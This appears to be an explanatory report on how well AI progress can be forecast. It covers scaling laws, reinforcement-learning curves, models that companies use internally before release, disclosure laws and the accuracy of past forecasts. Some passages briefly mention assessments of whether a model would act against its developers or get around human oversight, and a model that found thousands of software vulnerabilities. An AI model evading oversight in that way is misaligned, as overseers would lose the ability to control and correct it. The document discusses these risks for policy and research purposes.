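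On a test of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to one, this was true of only 40%, and accuracy correlated with compute even more weakly. Switching to the Brier score, a smoother metric that gives partial credit for probabilities, was not enough to restore the strong correlation. This limits Schaeffer's own earlier argument about smoother metrics.

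In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how well losses at small scale predict task performance at larger scale. A simple linear law fitted closely in 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Averages are more dependable, but they are of little use to someone worried about one particular skill. Researchers cited by Schaeffer and colleagues got clearer trends when they combined dozens of tests.

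Loss remains a good guide to which of two designs is better. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have about equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. When they checked this by plotting accuracy against loss, two designs with different training difficulties fell on the same line. A developer can therefore use loss to improve a model without knowing which abilities the improvement will bring. The relation between loss and ability no longer holds when the data changes, so a company that adds a large collection of code for its next model cannot assume that the old relation will still apply.

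### Forecasts from other people's models

People who lack the compute to train a ladder of models can use models that others have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 77 open models from 21 families. The three researchers, at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Stanford, did not train any of them.

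Models from different families are hard to compare by compute, because one developer may get much more out of the same number of operations than another. The group therefore started with scores on eight standard tests in subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in the scores. The first dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%.

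This is what researchers mean by a *low-rank capability space*: a model's eight scores follow closely from three numbers. The first number works roughly as an overall grade. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Two equations then connect compute to a harder task:

S ≈ θ log(C) + ν

E ≈ hσ(β·S + α)

S is the model's position in the capability space, and θ and ν describe how efficiently its family turns compute C into ability. E is the error on the harder task, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the remaining constants come from the fit. Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share the second equation, so dozens of models can contribute to one curve. Within each family, the first dimension of the capability space closely followed the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

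For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tried to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. They set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train Meta's open model Llama 2 7B and about a sixth of the top rung in the cost illustration. They included four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because the weaker models were already too good at them. Most of the jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. The group could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where performance would start to rise sharply, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone.

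They also registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to models that already existed. On two tests of AI agents, which act over many rounds, they predicted GPT-4's scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Very few strong models were available to check the agent predictions, since they held back only the top 10% on each test.

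This method makes foresight possible on a small budget. In one analysis, using 12 well-chosen models was nearly as accurate as using all 47. The method also supports the view that publication narrows the compute divide, because it could not exist without the models that developers released.

But an outsider can't use this method as early as a company can use its ladder of small training runs. To predict a model's score on a hard task, the outsider needs its scores on easier ones, which don't exist until somebody has tested the model. Before then, the outsider would have to estimate the model's place in the capability space from its compute and its family's efficiency, which closed developers keep secret. An outsider can therefore use observational scaling laws to predict what a model with given standard scores will probably do, but not when a company will have such a model.

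Ruan and colleagues list other limits. Their method doesn't help anyone design a training run. Some models may have seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. The experiments mostly used simple prompts, and the group left fine-tuning and heavy computation at run time for later work.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related method that starts from compute. For a given amount of compute, it estimates the high end of models' scores after *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. This upper limit rises steadily with compute, while raw models' scores often do not. An outsider who can estimate a planned run's compute can use the limit as a rough forecast, though a developer whose post-training method is better than any published one could exceed it.

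### What reinforcement learning changed

The GPT-4 forecasts were for a model that learned mainly by predicting text. Developers now spend far more on *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. They add that RL had no established scaling laws, so progress depended on large experiments that most academics could not run.

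The group, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to look for such laws. Even at the H100 price in the illustration, that is $1 million. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the power law developers use for loss:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ its starting value and A the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In the largest test, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training and correctly predicted performance up to 100,000.

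For GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated across a factor of a thousand or more in compute, while Khatri and colleagues extrapolated across a factor of two, or nearly three for a larger model. Khatri and colleagues did not try a thousandfold forecast, so their results do not show that one would fail. But early results can mislead in RL, because some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones. A small technical change can also move the performance ceiling. In one setting, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

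The curve also applies to only one model at a time. The larger of the group's two models had a much higher ceiling than the smaller one, and the group left for future work a law that covers model size and pretraining. Others have started working on one, mostly in mathematics. Until they succeed, a developer that wants to know how much RL will improve its new model has to start RL on that model. The forecast then depends on early results from an unreleased system, which only its owner can observe.

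University researchers can test how far such curves hold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did so at Berkeley with open models and computing time from ACCESS, a US programme funded by the National Science Foundation. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores but much less reliable for programming and planning.

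The team compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so the early fit did not show which one later results would follow. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version also trained on programming problems levelled off.

Success at mathematics was also a poor guide to performance in other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports negligible transfer from mathematics to unrelated tasks. A company whose RL curve for mathematics resembles earlier ones may still fail to predict how the same training will change the model's skill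 at hacking.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A reasoning model's results depend on how much compute the user allows for its written reasoning, so a forecast for short answers can underestimate the model. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. They still predicted the later part of the longer run from its early part.

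Users can also use compute to make repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. One success may be enough if a computer can check the result, as when finding a password.

RL can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt but reduce the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. The Berkeley experiments compared results for one attempt and for 1,024, and this was the most common pattern, especially in mathematics. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. A forecast of what a model can do is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts the model gets.

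The BoxNet figures also suggest a way to see some abilities early. Before any RL, the model could already solve a third of the puzzles given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues argue that RL can produce such gains by making rare but successful strategies more common, without adding new ones. In their comparison, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original never used it. To get this kind of warning, a tester has to pay for a thousand answers per question and needs access to the model before RL, which closed developers rarely give to outsiders.

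Observational scaling laws work because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If RL improves mathematics but leaves other skills unchanged or makes them worse, the same three numbers may no longer describe a model accurately, and curves fitted to the open models of 2024 could give wrong predictions. Outsiders can refit the curves to newer open models, but only after developers release some that had the same kind of training.

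## Models that companies held before the public knew of them

Once a model exists, its developer can test it instead of forecasting what it will do, while outsiders have to wait until the company announces or releases it, or news of it leaks. The *insider lead* is how long people inside an AI company know something before well-informed outsiders do. Much of this lead builds up during *internal deployment*, when a company uses a model for its own work before or without releasing it.

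Release dates alone are a misleading measure of a company's lead over the public, because the company can announce what a model has done long before it lets outsiders use it.

| Model | Inside the company | When the public learned of it | When the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Project under way by November 2023 | Codename in November 2023, model in September 2024 | September 2024 |
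| Mathematics-olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Still unreleased in late August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Leak on 26 March, test results on 7 April | Selected customers by 7 April, a successor in June |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In heavy use by August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | No release planned |

### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, about seven months before release. This figure comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI's staff had already forecast the model's loss, and from about August 2022 they could also ask it questions. They did not yet know everything the released product would do, because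 post-training was still to come.

A few outsiders also had early access to GPT-4. Miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that OpenAI began recruiting external experts to probe the model in August 2022, though OpenAI did not state how long they had access. Everyone else first saw ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The teachers and officials who spent that winter deciding how to respond were therefore preparing for a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, and the delay left them without an accurate picture of what was coming. A specific harm that earlier news would have prevented is harder to identify, and OpenAI used part of the time to look for faults.

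OpenAI kept quiet about the method behind o1 as well as the model itself. Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when a project codenamed Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when in that period the project first produced a model as good as the final one, so the company may have had such a model for less than ten months.

During those months, insiders could see that reinforcement learning on written reasoning brought large gains in some areas, while outsiders had only the codename and speculation. A forecaster who extended the old pretraining curves would have missed this new way of turning compute into ability, and safety researchers lost time they could have used to study how such models reason. Other companies may not have known about the method either. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed they did.

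### The olympiad model and Mythos

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August but planned to hold the olympiad model back for months, as Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Forecasters could use the result immediately, but they could not test the model on anything else, and the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier suggest that a mathematics score is a poor guide to skills such as hacking. The wait probably did most people little harm.

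Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, Anthropic says it first did an alignment assessment, a check for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) puts the testing window before wide internal use at 24 hours.

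The public heard about Mythos by accident. On 26 March Fortune (2026) told Anthropic that anyone could search a store of its unpublished material, including a draft blog post about the model. Anthropic blamed human error and closed public access. Leaks like this show that a model exists but give outsiders little they can check. Around the same time, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. To describe Spud's abilities, the outlet had only an internal promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the model would "really accelerate the economy".

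Anthropic published test results for Mythos on 7 April, six weeks after internal deployment going by the dates, though Buck and Anders put the gap at one month. By 7 April, staff were using the model widely for coding, generating data and other work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by more than earlier releases had improved on theirs.

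Staff also knew that much common software was unsafe. In about a month of tests, Mythos found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other code, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Developers had fixed one that had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, but 99% of the vulnerabilities still needed attention. Anthropic had not reported how many it had confirmed.

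People who maintain such software would have wanted to know immediately that a tool like this existed, so they could set staff aside for repairs. Holding back the model in February protected people because attackers could have used it to find the same flaws. Keeping its existence secret did not add to that protection, although Anthropic needed some of the six weeks to find out what the model could do.

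Anthropic widened access sooner than its first warnings had suggested. On 28 May, it announced that stronger safeguards would let it offer models of this level to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Ordinary customers thus got access to models of this level three to four months after Anthropic's own staff.

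### The 2.5-month estimate

In spring 2026 Buck tried to quantify the insider lead. He compared joining a frontier AI company, where he would see the private information its employees see, with having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. He asked what value of *n* would make the two equally useful to someone who wants AI to go well. His median guess was 2.5 months, which he reports was similar to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

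The number measures how useful the information is, not how long a company keeps it secret. A company could hide a model for seven months and still give its staff only a short lead, in Buck's sense, if little of what they learned would have changed an outside researcher's plans.

Buck and Anders divide inside information into three kinds and consider information about safety work the most valuable. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains models to behave well, which problems come up and how it prevents misuse. Very little is public about how frontier companies carry out *character training*, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for skills. Employees can also judge which colleagues would make good decisions under pressure if a model turned out to be dangerous, which isn't strictly secret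 but is hard for outsiders to assess.

Knowledge of capabilities ranks second, and the two main examples are GPT-4 and o1. Knowledge of algorithms and model designs ranks last. Buck thinks no publicly known design change since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment, but he makes exceptions for three algorithmic secrets. The first is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published them. The second is the use of reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The third is that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains, which he believes OpenAI's staff learned early.

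He gives several reasons why the total is small:

- Employees see the secrets of one company only, and the important one may be at a competitor.
- Companies restrict information internally. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap between a researcher like him and the chief executive.
- Competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them.
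- Open-weight models show outsiders many of the methods that closed developers use.
- Insiders get surprised as well. ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was better than most staff at American companies expected.

The estimate is Buck's own guess, and he writes that he is not very sure of it. The staff he consulted were not a random sample, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. He also leaves out what employees can do with a new model besides learn about it. That omission matters for a university group, which loses months when it could have run experiments.

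Buck is also unusual in that he often talks to researchers at frontier companies, so the crystal ball would show him what they will say privately as well as what will be published. A civil servant or a university group without such contacts would be further behind, by 2.5 months plus the time it takes for private information to become public. Nobody has measured that second delay, but it could well be the longer of the two for a new training method, which a company may discuss informally for months and never describe in print.

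The argument from open-weight models is only partly right. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. That comparison covers only released models, so open-weight models are further behind the unreleased models that companies are using internally.

### When a company stops releasing its best model

Buck and Anders expect the lead to shrink in the short term but warn that it could then grow sharply. If a company's models begin to speed up its own research, it may get so far ahead of its competitors that it no longer needs to release them to stay competitive. Rumours about unreleased models might also stop. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, outsiders would fall further behind because more would happen each month. The public might not learn that a decision about safety was needed until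 it was irreversible.

The products that companies do release may also reveal less about the underlying models. A customer who can send text straight to a model can study how it responds, but one who buys a finished research assistant or coding agent sees a result and often can't tell which steps the model took to reach it. These finished products have higher profit margins, so companies have a reason to sell more of them.

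Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies would increasingly keep their best models for internal use. They note that AI researchers are among a company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that does this work would help its owner build a better one. Selling access would help rivals do the same, so the leading company would gain by cutting back its releases. Stix and colleagues fear that it could accumulate economic and political power unnoticed, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

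Acharya and Delaney make a similar case but worry more about security. Hidden models attract thieves, who may get to them even if the public doesn't know they exist. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A hostile outsider could learn of a capability through such a breach or leak before any regulator did.

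They also see an advantage in the delay, which they call an *adaptation buffer*. If a company gives security firms early access to a model, those firms can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos roughly followed this pattern. The benefit goes to those the company invites, and a separate dispute arose over which governments were included.

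Both sides agree that companies are competing hard, but they draw opposite conclusions. Buck and Anders think a company must release its best model soon or lose customers to a rival. Stix and colleagues think winning the race to automate research could become more valuable than keeping customers. They concede that outsiders know very little about how companies use their internal models, and their argument concerns future systems more than those of 2025.

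The Anthropic cases fit neither view fully. The company released a Mythos-class model within months, as Buck and Anders would expect. But in August 2026 it disclosed Model 2, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell. Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos improved on Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence of a large hidden gap, but it does show that a company may keep using a better model than any it sells.

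Anthropic's staff had months of experience with Model 2 but still did not know exactly how capable it was. The company wrote that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Outsiders had no good way to measure the model's capabilities either.

### What disclosure law reaches

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in one of the reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to cover an internal model only if the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now go further in some respects, but the public learns little from them about models that companies keep internal.

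California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, have nearly identical rules on models that companies have not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A model kept inside the company, like Model 2, would not require a report.

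Both laws have separate rules for internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments.

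Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work. A model can go from an experiment to an everyday tool without any single decision to deploy it, so the developer must judge when the duty begins. The state also receives summaries rather than test data, and neither law gives it an independent way to check them.

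Anthropic published its results for Mythos six weeks after staff began using it, so a quarterly summary could have reached California after the public already knew. The lead on GPT-4 was seven months, so quarterly summaries would probably have given the state an early warning, though the public would still have waited until March 2023.

The laws require faster reports when something goes wrong:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
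|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | No |

Incident reports to regulators cover failures but not the months of ordinary use before them. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. California's whistleblower protection may be the most direct way for an official to learn of an undisclosed model, but it depends on an employee who recognises the danger and accepts the risk to their career.

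The European rules are harder to interpret. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper take to include internal deployment in the EU. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they argue that a company can't rely on this exemption when it uses a model to speed up its commercial development. For the general-purpose models that underlie such systems, the Act refers to placing a model on the market. Under a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act would therefore probably cover most internal models that companies put to practical use.

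Signatories to the code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they have to provide a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. This is in tension with their reading of the recital, because if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, internal models might require a detailed report too. The code also lets the provider decide whether a change to a model is important enough to require an update.

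The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law in the United States, would let the government ask developers for code, training data and model parameters. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and they would have no obvious reason to ask a developer that kept a powerful model to itself. The bill's main penalty would also apply only if a developer released a model to others.

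### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that developers should report about internal models. They count a model as internal even if customers can also use it, provided the company relies on it for sensitive work such as AI research or generating training data. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment more narrowly, as use by the developer alone. Their definition would have stopped applying to Mythos once the first customers received it, although Anthropic's staff continued to use it heavily.

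Their full list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would start with four items:

- how internal models differ in ability from public ones in relevant areas
- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- what safety measures it applies
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The first item comes closest to measuring the insider lead. If OpenAI had reported it in 2022, officials would have known that a model well ahead of GPT-3.5 existed, even without its name or any technical details. Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Reporting significant changes would matter most for a model like Mythos, because Anthropic announced it well within 90 days.

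Companies have reason to object to a report that could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release. Rivals might also speed up their own internal research if they learned that a company had moved much of its compute there. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only general summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This protects trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on those evaluators to notice a danger and speak up.

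Someone also has to check whether the reports are true, which requires access to the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first attempt at this by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used the models. METR could publish its overall report without the companies' approval, but each company could redact its own non-public information. Each could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public.

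## Whether insiders have forecast AI progress better than outsiders

If compute and early access to models give company staff foresight, their predictions should be more accurate than those of people who rely on public information. Both groups have made predictions for dates that have now passed.

Outsiders' forecasts are easier to check than insiders'. Many outsiders answered surveys with fixed questions and deadlines, while company leaders mostly made predictions in interviews and essays, often too vaguely to be judged right or wrong.

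### What outsiders predicted for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, invited its followers to forecast the year's progress, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended trends in public data to forecast January 2026 results on three of the tests the survey covered.

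| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median for end of 2025 | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
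| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and moderately wrong on two other benchmarks. The forecasters had some help because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. On hacking, the survey median was 20 points too low and the trend forecast was 16 points too low.

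For SWE-bench and Cybench, the table gives the trend forecast for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts. Pimpale and colleagues forecast only 54% and 55%, respectively, for models with a simple set-up. They had no RE-Bench data for models with optimised tools and prompts, which partly explains why that forecast was too low. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so about a year earlier than expected, though the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the shift to long written reasoning.

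The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' risk in several areas would rise during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It was 0.258 for these forecasts, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but it is worrying that outsiders' largest errors included cybersecurity and biological weapons, where early warning matters most.

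Some of those errors were about companies' behaviour. Several respondents thought that developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because of the scrutiny that would follow. Company staff would have known more about that, and about revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The AI Digest had given respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, although the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Applying the forecasters' growth rate to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which closes two-fifths of the gap, and the rest was growth they did not expect.

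Some of the respondents may also have been insiders. Nearly three-quarters claimed professional or academic experience in AI, which could include jobs at the companies whose progress they were forecasting.

### How much a secret compute figure is worth

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether a developer's undisclosed compute figures would improve a forecast considerably. They took 38 existing models, pretended to know only the earlier ones, and predicted how the best of the later ones would score on six tests.

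Their preferred method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date x to its Elo rating z, which reflects how often users prefer its answers to those of other models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve σ from that rating to the test score y:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The letters c, d, e and f are constants from the fit. With release dates, the typical error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the release date with training compute raised the error to 0.197. Dates also gave a smaller error than compute when a general ability score calculated from other tests replaced Elo (0.082 against 0.105). Compute gave a slightly smaller error only without the middle step (0.119 against 0.125).

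A release date probably works well because it reflects both growing compute and better algorithms, and anyone can look it up. This weakens the claim that hidden compute figures keep outsiders from forecasting ordinary progress. However, a forecast based on dates assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a capability jump. The comparison also leaves out everything else a developer knows about its next model, such as early test results.

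Forecasters have made larger errors about algorithms than about compute. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on a long-range forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. According to the retrospective, the actual rate was 200%. Cotra took her estimate mainly from a paper by two OpenAI researchers, who were insiders but had measured progress on an older and easier task. Staff who test new algorithms every week might have noticed the difference sooner.

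### Panels of experts and superforecasters

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares experts with *superforecasters*, people who have predicted events unusually well in the past. It analyses forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. The tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so this result doesn't show which group forecast AI progress better.

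The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers questions about AI research and development, the value and hiring of technology companies, and the construction of data centres.

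*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A single event can't show whether 60% was right, although a very early solution would suggest that it was too low.

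Small differences in wording can change what such a panel measures. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report was corrected after a reader, titotal, found an error in how it had framed one question. The question involved predicting other people's judgement rather than what AI will do.

These comparisons also don't group people by access to compute, so they are a poor test of the argument about compute. An expert might be a professor with a few chips or an industry leader with access to an unreleased model. Superforecasters differ from both in forecasting skill as well as knowledge. If experts beat superforecasters, expertise could explain the result just as well as early access to models.

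### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and surpass humans by the end of 2027. The group treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo was a former insider who had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI.

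In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of change in each quantity they checked with its pace in the scenario's first year. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

The individual results behind this average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average gives 0.75 for the first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories instead, which gave their own scenario a lower score.

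They could not settle one of the compute predictions because companies disclose so little about their training runs, which had also affected the forecast itself. Their best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, but they couldn't rule out a larger one.

The scenario also overstated concentration. In it, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

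Kokotajlo's career allows a rough comparison of one person's forecasts before and after he had inside access. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the period. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he is a friendly judge. Still, Kokotajlo's best-known success came from public information. *AI 2027*, which he helped write after leaving OpenAI, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, though its claims were more precise and therefore easier to fault.

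He added almost nothing to the public record during his time at OpenAI. He had promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond, but the company limited what he could speculate about in public, and the sequel did not appear while he worked there. The insider forecasts that anyone can score are therefore a skewed sample, mostly from executives, who are free to speak, and from people who have left.

### Predictions from company leaders

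In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software in May 2026, fourteen months after his prediction. His forecast was too early even for his own company, where staff used the models heavily. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so he was right to expect a large rise. The AI Digest did not ask about this, so there is no outsider median to compare with his forecast.

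OpenAI set a target of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. This counts as a successful forecast, but a weak one, because OpenAI chose the definition and measured the result itself. A company can also direct staff and compute towards its own target, which a forecaster of outside events can't do. The strongest insider success is still OpenAI's use of much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss, a quantity the public never sees.

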